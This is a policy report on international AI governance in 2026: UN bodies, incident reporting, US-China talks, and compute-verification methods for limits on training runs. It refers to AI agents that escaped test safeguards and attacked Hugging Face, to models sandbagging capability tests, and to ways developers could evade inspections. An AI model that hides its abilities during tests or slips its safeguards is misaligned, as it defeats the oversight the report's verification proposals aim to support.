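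Spreading capacity is the function that money would help most. In allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, described developing countries' fear that they may never catch up. At the Shanghai conference, organisers offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). That would be about 135 places for each of WAICO's 37 members other than China. In February Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion. At the prices in the previous section, that would buy starter awards of computing time for 5,000 research teams every year for 30 years, though most of the money would be better spent on salaries and teaching.

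International inspection is difficult because it requires the developer's permission. An international team could test a finished model, since this takes little computing power, but only if the developer gave it access. National institutes have this access because companies want good relations with their governments or because a law requires it. Neither reason would apply to a UN team unless the host country gave it some authority. An agency that checks whether the United States and China comply with limits would need much stronger rights than any existing body has.

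### Reporting accidents

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks countries should do whatever they can at home and leave the UN the problems that cross borders. She suggests that the UN detect AI incidents and share information about them. This is probably the best new task for an international body, because every country benefits from an early warning and nobody has to reveal how to build a better model.

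The OECD already collects reports of AI incidents from the news, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. But news reports miss incidents that companies keep quiet, and EU regulators have no duty to warn countries outside the EU, such as Brazil. Public health has a better system under the International Health Regulations, where a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

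An AI version could work similarly. A developer whose agents had broken out of a test would tell its own government, which would send a short notice to a shared office. The notice would describe what the agents did and which safeguard failed, but leave out the model's design and any unfixed software flaw. The office would pass it on to other governments and developers within a day or two. After the July attack on Hugging Face, other developers had to wait until the following month for METR's detailed account.

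Such a system would need American participation above all, since most frontier developers are in the United States. A company might hesitate to report an accident that could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. Aviation authorities deal with this by protecting people who report honest mistakes, and an AI scheme would need a similar rule for accidents that cause no serious harm.

### Are universal bodies too slow?

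The record only partly supports critics of the UN who argue that a body with 193 members can't keep up with the technology and that a few capable states should act first.

| Agreement | Time to reach it | Who negotiated or signed | What it created |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | 5 months | seven countries and the EU | voluntary code |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 11 months from the decision in principle | 193 countries | advisory bodies |
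| WAICO agreement | 12 months from China's proposal | 29 countries | an organisation |
| Council of Europe convention | about 2 years | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | binding rules |

The G7 was the fastest to agree a text, but the slowest was a regional organisation of mostly like-minded states. How long an agreement takes seems to depend at least as much on how much it requires of countries as on how many of them negotiate it. China founded WAICO within a year because it did most of the preparation itself and asked its partners for little. Nobody has yet tried to negotiate binding limits on frontier models in any of these bodies, so the table can't show how long that would take.

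The UN's defenders reply that small groups of countries lack legitimacy. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. People in those 118 countries use the same models and can suffer the same attacks. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times warns that the EU could also end up in a weak position, writing rules for products it doesn't make while the US and China deal with each other directly.

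How much legitimacy a body needs depends on its task. A scientific panel chosen only by rich countries would have trouble persuading other countries, and an accident-reporting system works better the more countries join. But a limit on the largest training runs needs the consent of the few governments that host the developers. Waiting for 193 countries to agree would delay it without making American or Chinese companies any more likely to comply. The other countries still have a claim to see the results, since they would share the harm if the limit failed.

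Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, for example, and five months later governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and regular contact with both sides in the Cold War.

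A crisis doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty, and they left the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later. By then the United States had announced that it would leave the World Health Organization. The AI accidents of 2026 led companies to pause some of their work, but Oweke didn't expect the new concern to change anything material at the UN in the short run.

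Governments that accept Chatham House's argument should draft agreements now. A two-page agreement on reporting accidents, with a list of contacts and an office ready to receive the first notice, would cost very little to prepare. Ministers could sign it within weeks of a serious accident instead of starting negotiations.

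## Could the United States and China agree to slow down, and could anyone check?

The United States and China could probably agree on a few narrow rules, such as warning each other about AI accidents, but by December 2026 neither had accepted a slower pace of development. If both countries let inspectors into their data centres, existing methods could do much to check a limit on the largest training runs. Nobody can yet reliably check what a company's chips are doing, though, without also seeing the company's secrets.

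### From a letter in July to a summit in November

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" that would keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The two countries had only a narrow agreement to build on, made in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

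On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

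The letter's signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to slow down, and The Decoder notes that they disagree with one another. The cautious wording made the letter easy to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman, shaken by his company's attack on Hugging Face, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

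In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers the problems they needed to study.

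Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to admit them too, and that Elon Musk doubted research would slow but said companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a voluntary scheme, but not a reason to reject a law that would bind Anthropic as well.

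Less than two weeks later Xi visited Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American text, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes much the same agreement but uses "artificial intelligence". Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The next session is due by November.

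In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wants a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

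Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

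| Event in 2026 | Who promised something | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | nobody | – |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | to admit outside evaluators |
| Washington summit, September | both governments | to hold talks and set up an incident channel |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic | first voluntary steps towards the law he proposes |
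| Shenzhen meeting, November | both presidents, orally | to keep humans involved in military decisions |

### Would the incident channel help?

A channel between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government whose agents did it would need a quick way to convince the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

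Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments haven't said publicly which incidents the new channel covers or what each must report. A stolen model, a runaway agent and a market crash would each need different experts on the phone. Either government may also refuse to take a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the two militaries had crisis lines. A short list of incidents that require a call within hours would make the new channel much more useful.

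### Why both governments refuse to slow down

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he claimed the country was at least a year ahead of China and didn't want to share technology. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology but wanted to manage its "bad elements", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

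China's refusal is less explicit. Its officials favour human control and a central role for the UN, but they haven't offered to limit their own companies' development. The state newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing has some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China while the two countries negotiate, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

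Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the talks to continue because Trump feels secure in his lead. But Chan considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

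The talks may still produce something useful. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He has also named runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments want to prevent these dangers and can work on them without either giving up a lead.

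### What an agreement could limit

| Limit on | What inspectors would measure | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | number of chips, running time and efficiency | hide chips, or split one run into several |
| Dangerous capabilities | results on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | train the model to fail the tests |
| Automated AI research | compute used by research agents, and who approves their work | label the agents as ordinary coding assistants |
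| Deployment | who can use a model, and for what | use it in secret inside the company or the army |

Compute is the easiest thing to measure from outside, but a fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these increase effective compute roughly 13.5-fold a year. If a treaty froze compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, what is now a year's progress would take about 2.4 years, and an ability expected in 5 years would take almost 12. Algorithms might improve more slowly, since researchers need compute to test ideas, or faster if AI agents do more of the research.

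A limit on capabilities directly targets the danger because it restricts models based on what they can do, such as design a virus, rather than on their size. Testers can show that a model has a skill, but showing that a model lacks one is much harder. They may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have learned to hide the skill during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

Automated research worries the signatories of the July letter most, and it is the hardest of the four to define because the same agent can repair a shopping website or a training program. A rule could require a person to approve each major change to a model, but an engineer who approves 200 changes a day isn't really controlling them. Inspectors would do better to measure how much compute the agents use for experiments and to require new safety tests whenever a model has improved by an agreed amount.

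Deployment is easy to observe if a company sells its model openly. Limiting deployment would give defenders time to prepare for a new hacking tool, but it would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

A sensible agreement would use compute to decide which models must be tested, and use the capabilities found in testing to decide whether developers may continue training or release them. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, for example, would have to pass tests before either step. Smaller models would need spot checks, because better algorithms can make them dangerous too.

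### How inspectors would check, step by step

Each country would declare its large data centres, with the number and type of chips and the power supply at each. The other country could compare the list with satellite images, which can show the cooling equipment, substations and new power lines that large sites need. It could also look for undeclared sites in building permits, electricity data and equipment orders. These checks would show where a big data centre is, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

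Inspectors would then track the chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it to a declared site. They would also need access to Chinese factories, because Huawei's chips never pass through TSMC under the present controls. Every year the inspectors would check a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for any that were missing.

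Timing a chip's replies can help to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key.

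Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without publishing the model. From time to time, each chip would store a short fingerprint of the parameters it was working on. Nobody could reconstruct the parameters from the fingerprint, but different parameters would produce a different fingerprint. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run inside a secure room. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen steps on trusted machines and check that the results matched the stored fingerprints.

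Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret training run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors check n at random, they miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and n = 300, the probability of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one suspicious chip. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the fingerprints are genuine and that the secret chips are among those the inspectors can choose from.

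Inspectors would also visit sites, some at short notice. They could seal equipment, install cameras and measure how much data the chips exchange, since ordinary training usually requires more communication between chips than running a finished model does. This test is becoming less reliable because in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents, chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts at a task.

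Finally, a large secret training run needs engineers, chip buyers and electricians, any of whom could report it. A treaty could offer them money, legal protection and a new home abroad. California's law on frontier AI already protects some employees who report serious dangers. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would take a far greater risk, so inspectors could rely less on whistleblowers to reveal Chinese violations than American ones.

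### How big could a secret training run be?

Whether anyone could check an agreement depends on how small a site inspectors can reliably find. Suppose they find every undeclared data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts. The EU's plan for a large gigafactory allows 1.5 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent chip, so a site just under the limit could hold about 6,700 such chips. The Swiss team's figures for Apertus imply about 1.12 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. At that rate, the site could perform about 6.6 × 10^25 operations in a year (6,700 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.12 × 10^18). That is more than three times the estimated training compute for GPT-4 and about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4.

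| What inspectors fail to notice | H100-equivalents | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A small cluster | 1,000 | 9.8 × 10^24 operations |
| One 10-megawatt site | 6,700 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Ten linked 10-megawatt sites | 67,000 | 2.9–3.9 × 10^26 |
| 1% of the world's AI chips, in one place | 171,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

For the ten sites, the table assumes that splitting a run makes it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower, as in the experiment Belfield cites. Even so, they could complete a run more than half the size of Grok 4's with about a tenth as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. Inspectors therefore have to track chips as well as look for large buildings. Their count must also be accurate, because losing track of one chip in a hundred could hide a run more than three times the size of Grok 4's, as the last row shows.

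A high cap on training runs is much easier to check than a ban. A hidden run of 6.6 × 10^25 operations would gain a cheat nothing if everyone may use up to 5 × 10^26, but it could put the cheat ahead of everyone if the treaty bans all large training runs. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want countries to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. That would limit each unregistered cluster to about 1.6 × 10^23 operations a year, less than half of what BLOOM needed, but inspectors would have to keep track of a vast number of small machines.

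Better algorithms also make cheating easier. If they keep reducing the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then in three years a training run of 6.6 × 10^25 operations could achieve what takes 1.8 × 10^27 today.

### What works now and what needs years

| Method | Usable in 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | yes | can't show what chips are doing |
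| Counting chips on site | yes, with the host's permission | misses undeclared sites |
| Checking a chip's location | partly | needs a secure key in each chip |
| Whistleblowers | yes, mainly in democracies | a Chinese informant risks severe punishment |
| Checking workloads without seeing secrets | no | needs new devices that hackers can't fool |

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people. They concluded that states could eventually use several of these together, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. But they also found that most of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

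New chips alone wouldn't solve the problem quickly. Suppose inspectors can verify what every chip made from 2027 on has done, and the world's computing power doubles each year. If the world started with 17.1 million H100-equivalents and all of them still worked after three years, these older chips would provide an eighth of the total. Inspectors would have to combine the new technology with ordinary visits for many years, or the treaty would have to fund payments to owners who scrap old chips.

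The two governments can prepare without agreeing to slow down. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare methods of verification. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the necessary technical skills together. In a useful first experiment, American and Chinese engineers would try to cheat a monitoring device on a small, harmless training run. They would learn whether the device works before either country had to rely on it to monitor a frontier model.

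### Which institution would run it?

Belfield's plan would reserve advanced chips for states with certified AI regulation. An international agency would check the national rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the ban on imports by other states. The threat of losing chips gives most countries a strong reason to join, but China has a weaker one because it already limits chip imports and is developing its own chips. The United States would also have to admit foreign inspectors, and its Senate approves treaties only by a two-thirds majority.

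The proposed agency would most resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in how it counts dangerous material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and plans its inspections to detect if that much goes missing. An AI agency could work out how many chips would break the limit, which for a cap of 10^26 operations is about 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, this number of chips would have to fall as algorithms and chips improve. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA learned that checking declared sites isn't enough. Countries can now give it wider access under an additional agreement drawn up in 1997.

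The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how to keep limits up to date. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement would need something similar, although the United States and China would surely both insist on a veto. The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders, as Belfield's chip agreement would. But protecting the ozone layer was easier in other respects. Industry could replace most of the harmful chemicals, and scientists can detect violations in the air, which they could not do with a secret training run. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of a banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

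Others want governments to agree on a few red lines first and create an inspection body later. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so with weeks left before the deadline.

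Starting an agreement without inspections is quick but risky. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and left verification for later. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. An AI agreement should therefore start by banning acts that the victim can see, such as an attack on a power grid, and set a date by which inspections for less visible acts must begin. The oral understanding from Shenzhen has the same weakness as the 1972 ban, because a foreign government can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just followed a machine's recommendation.

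In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme based on testing models for dangerous capabilities. If a test finds one, the developer pauses some of its work and tells its competitors, who pause related work too. They all resume only after putting adequate protections in place. Developers could do this voluntarily, by contract or because a law requires it. A shared auditor could also test all their models. In the United States, companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support.

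The scheme depends on evaluators who have enough access and whom the competitors trust. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the companies' first attempts at embedding evaluators but finds that the companies aren't giving them everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Beijing and Washington would each be unlikely to rely on evaluators from the other country to check that country's own companies, such as Anthropic or DeepSeek. Joint teams would be more credible, but they would also give each country an opportunity to spy. To limit that risk, the teams could agree on a test, watch it run on the developer's own machines and take away only the score.

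### Cheating, lost leads and lost benefits

Critics say that China would cheat, and some Chinese officials probably expect the same of the United States. An inspection system can't catch everything, but it needs to catch violations early enough for the other side to respond, and to make cheating slow and expensive. A country that has to build ten secret sites, obtain 67,000 chips and keep thousands of workers quiet may decide cheating isn't worth the trouble. But if inspectors are likely to notice only after the secret model is finished, the critics are right and the other country shouldn't sign.

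Trump complained in September that those who want to slow AI down "want to stop our progress because we're leading". Whether a slowdown would cost the United States its lead depends on how the two countries set the limit. Grok 4 took an estimated 25 times as much compute as the biggest Chinese runs. Washington would reject a cap of 5 × 10^26 operations, because the United States would have to stop there and China would reach the cap in just over two years if its runs grow 4.5-fold a year. Beijing would reject a rule that each country's largest runs grow no more than twofold a year, because the United States would stay 25 times ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. A compromise could let China grow faster until it reached an agreed fraction of the American level, perhaps in return for earlier inspections.

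A slowdown could also concentrate power. If only a few approved companies may train large models, new competitors can't challenge them, and an agency that can look inside every data centre might abuse its access. Supporters of a halt to superintelligence concede that their plan would create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think racing creates more. An agreement can reduce this danger by covering only the largest sites, forbidding inspectors from reading customers' data and expiring after a few years unless governments renew it. Courts and parliaments would also need access to the inspectors' findings, which would be easier to arrange in the United States than in China.

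A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI would arrive evenly over 50 years, and an accident could destroy them all. A year's delay would lose 2% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than two percentage points. Even a worthwhile delay could come too late for people who need a cure this year. A limit on new frontier models should therefore leave hospitals and scientists free to use existing ones. Developers would also have to use the delay for safety research, because waiting alone would postpone the benefits without making an accident less likely.

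### What the public wants

Most Americans favour caution in developing AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that year, 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or to be developed only once it had been proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording may have influenced the answers, but Gallup's result is similar.

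According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people also signed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. They chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what the population as a whole thinks.

Americans who support safety rules may not support a deal with China. In the Gallup survey, about four in five Americans also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many must therefore want both caution and a lead, and a politician who offered only one could lose their support. Neither survey included a question about allowing Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

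Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China reach mainly educated people in cities, and this one didn't ask about a slowdown. Xi doesn't need voters' approval for a treaty, but he also faces little public pressure to seek one. Public pressure has begun to reach the US Congress. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

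## What can countries outside the two leaders achieve together?

Countries outside the United States and China can probably get frontier models tested before release, because the leading developers want to sell in their markets. They can do much less to slow development in either country. The EU already has binding powers over foreign developers, but the joint texts that middle powers signed in autumn 2026 have no legal force.

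### What middle powers have to bargain with

| Asset | How it could bring influence | What using it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | admit only models that pass certain tests | users may lose a model, and Washington may retaliate |
| Essential supplies | withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips | lost sales, harm to friendly chipmakers, retaliation |
| Energy and sites | host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models | electricity, land and a possible target in wartime |
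| Talent | staff joint laboratories and testing teams | high salaries |
| Testing institutes | find faults and publish them | companies may stop cooperating |
| Votes in international bodies | choose experts, set agendas, adopt standards | very little, but the leaders can ignore the result |

The Netherlands has the rarest of these assets in ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Refusing to deliver new machines would take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have. Refusing to maintain those machines would take effect sooner, but it would hurt TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea before any AI company in California. ASML also needs American parts, which gives the US government some influence over where the machines go. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that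 a new American measure to curb China's access to chips faced opposition in the Netherlands in December.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that using such supplies as pressure, as Leicht suggests, would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It might be safer for the suppliers to announce that they would review deliveries only if the United States cut their countries off from chips or models. Even this narrower threat would fail if one supplier made a separate deal.

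Countries with cheap electricity also have something developers want, since the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year, according to Chatham House. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. It also thinks a company would be more reluctant to cut off a country that used its models widely and owned a large share of it. But the cut-off of June 2026 came from the US government, and no contract with Anthropic would have prevented it. Wide use also makes a country suffer more from a cut-off.

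Hosting data centres also carries a military risk. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes these attacks as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

Talent is harder to use as leverage, because researchers can leave. Governments gain more by hiring some of them as testers. Britain's AI Security Institute already has staff and contacts with developers. In November Britain and Norway agreed to strengthen cooperation between their institutes on testing methods, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits the ministers only to explore this and other joint work. If no law guarantees an institute access to a company's models, it depends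 on the company's goodwill and has reason to hesitate before publishing an embarrassing result.

### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The AI Act guarantees such access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on foundation models, wherever the developer is based, if the developer offers the model in the EU. It can do four things:

- It can demand documents and information, such as the results of safety tests.
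- If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access through an API or by other technical means, which can include source code.
- It can tell the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk.
- It can restrict the model on the EU market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

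As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or taken a model off the market. Four months is a short time for such a case, since the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. But the EU may also lack the testers it needs to make good use of its legal right to inspect models. Before EU leaders held their first summit on AI in November, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

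### What if a developer stays away?

A developer can avoid these rules by not offering its model in Europe. Two earlier cases had different outcomes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access within a month. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models for images and text from the EU but released them elsewhere, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

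A developer is more likely to accept a rule if the market is worth more to it than the rule costs. Suppose a new model would earn its developer €1 billion in profit in the EU. The developer would accept a rule that costs it €700 million, but would stay out of the EU if the rule cost €1.3 billion. Now suppose Japan, the UK, Canada and South Korea adopt the same rule. The five economies together are about 1.6 times the size of the EU's, so if profits are in proportion, the developer would lose about €1.6 billion by staying out of all of them. The cost of the rule hardly changes, because one set of tests can serve every regulator. The developer would therefore accept the rule that costs €1.3 billion.

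Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their list of possible partners includes India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The countries would have to accept one another's tests. If each insisted on its own, the cost of testing would rise with every member and the coalition would lose most of its advantage.

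Testing is cheap enough for this to work. It needs little computing power, and its main cost is delay. In the example, if the €1 billion is a year's profit, waiting three months to sell in the EU would cost about €250 million. Competition also helps, because a developer that leaves Europe loses its customers there to rivals. But a demand to stop training would cost a developer far more than its European sales are worth, so it would probably give up the market first.

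If a developer did stay away, European companies would have to use weaker models while their foreign competitors used the best one. Europeans would still face some of the danger, since a hacker in another country could use the withheld model against a European hospital. The Act also gives the EU much less power over a model that nobody offers there. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside an American company. Threatening to keep a model off the market is a weak remedy for accidents that happen before its release.

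Washington might also intervene on the developer's behalf. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers would provoke a reaction, such as new licence conditions for advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors. The United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. A rule that applies equally to Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI would be easier to defend than one that seems aimed at American companies. Even so, the EU would have to decide beforehand how much retaliation it would accept for the sake of a safety test.

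### What leaders signed in autumn 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal with 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It then makes three requests:

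- Companies should develop open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

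Although the text uses the word "mandatory", it does not commit any signatory to passing a law. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to test the most powerful models. The other 12, including Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, could each adopt the same requirement without waiting for the UN.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the call when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action" but also as a promising sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate. Support later grew, with leaders from 31 countries joining an online follow-up meeting in late October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, which also reports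 that experts from interested states are to study possible international mechanisms.

France involved companies as well as governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which it announced on 9 November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands also signed. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reports that ten companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose frontier models' capabilities and risks, and to follow common technical standards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

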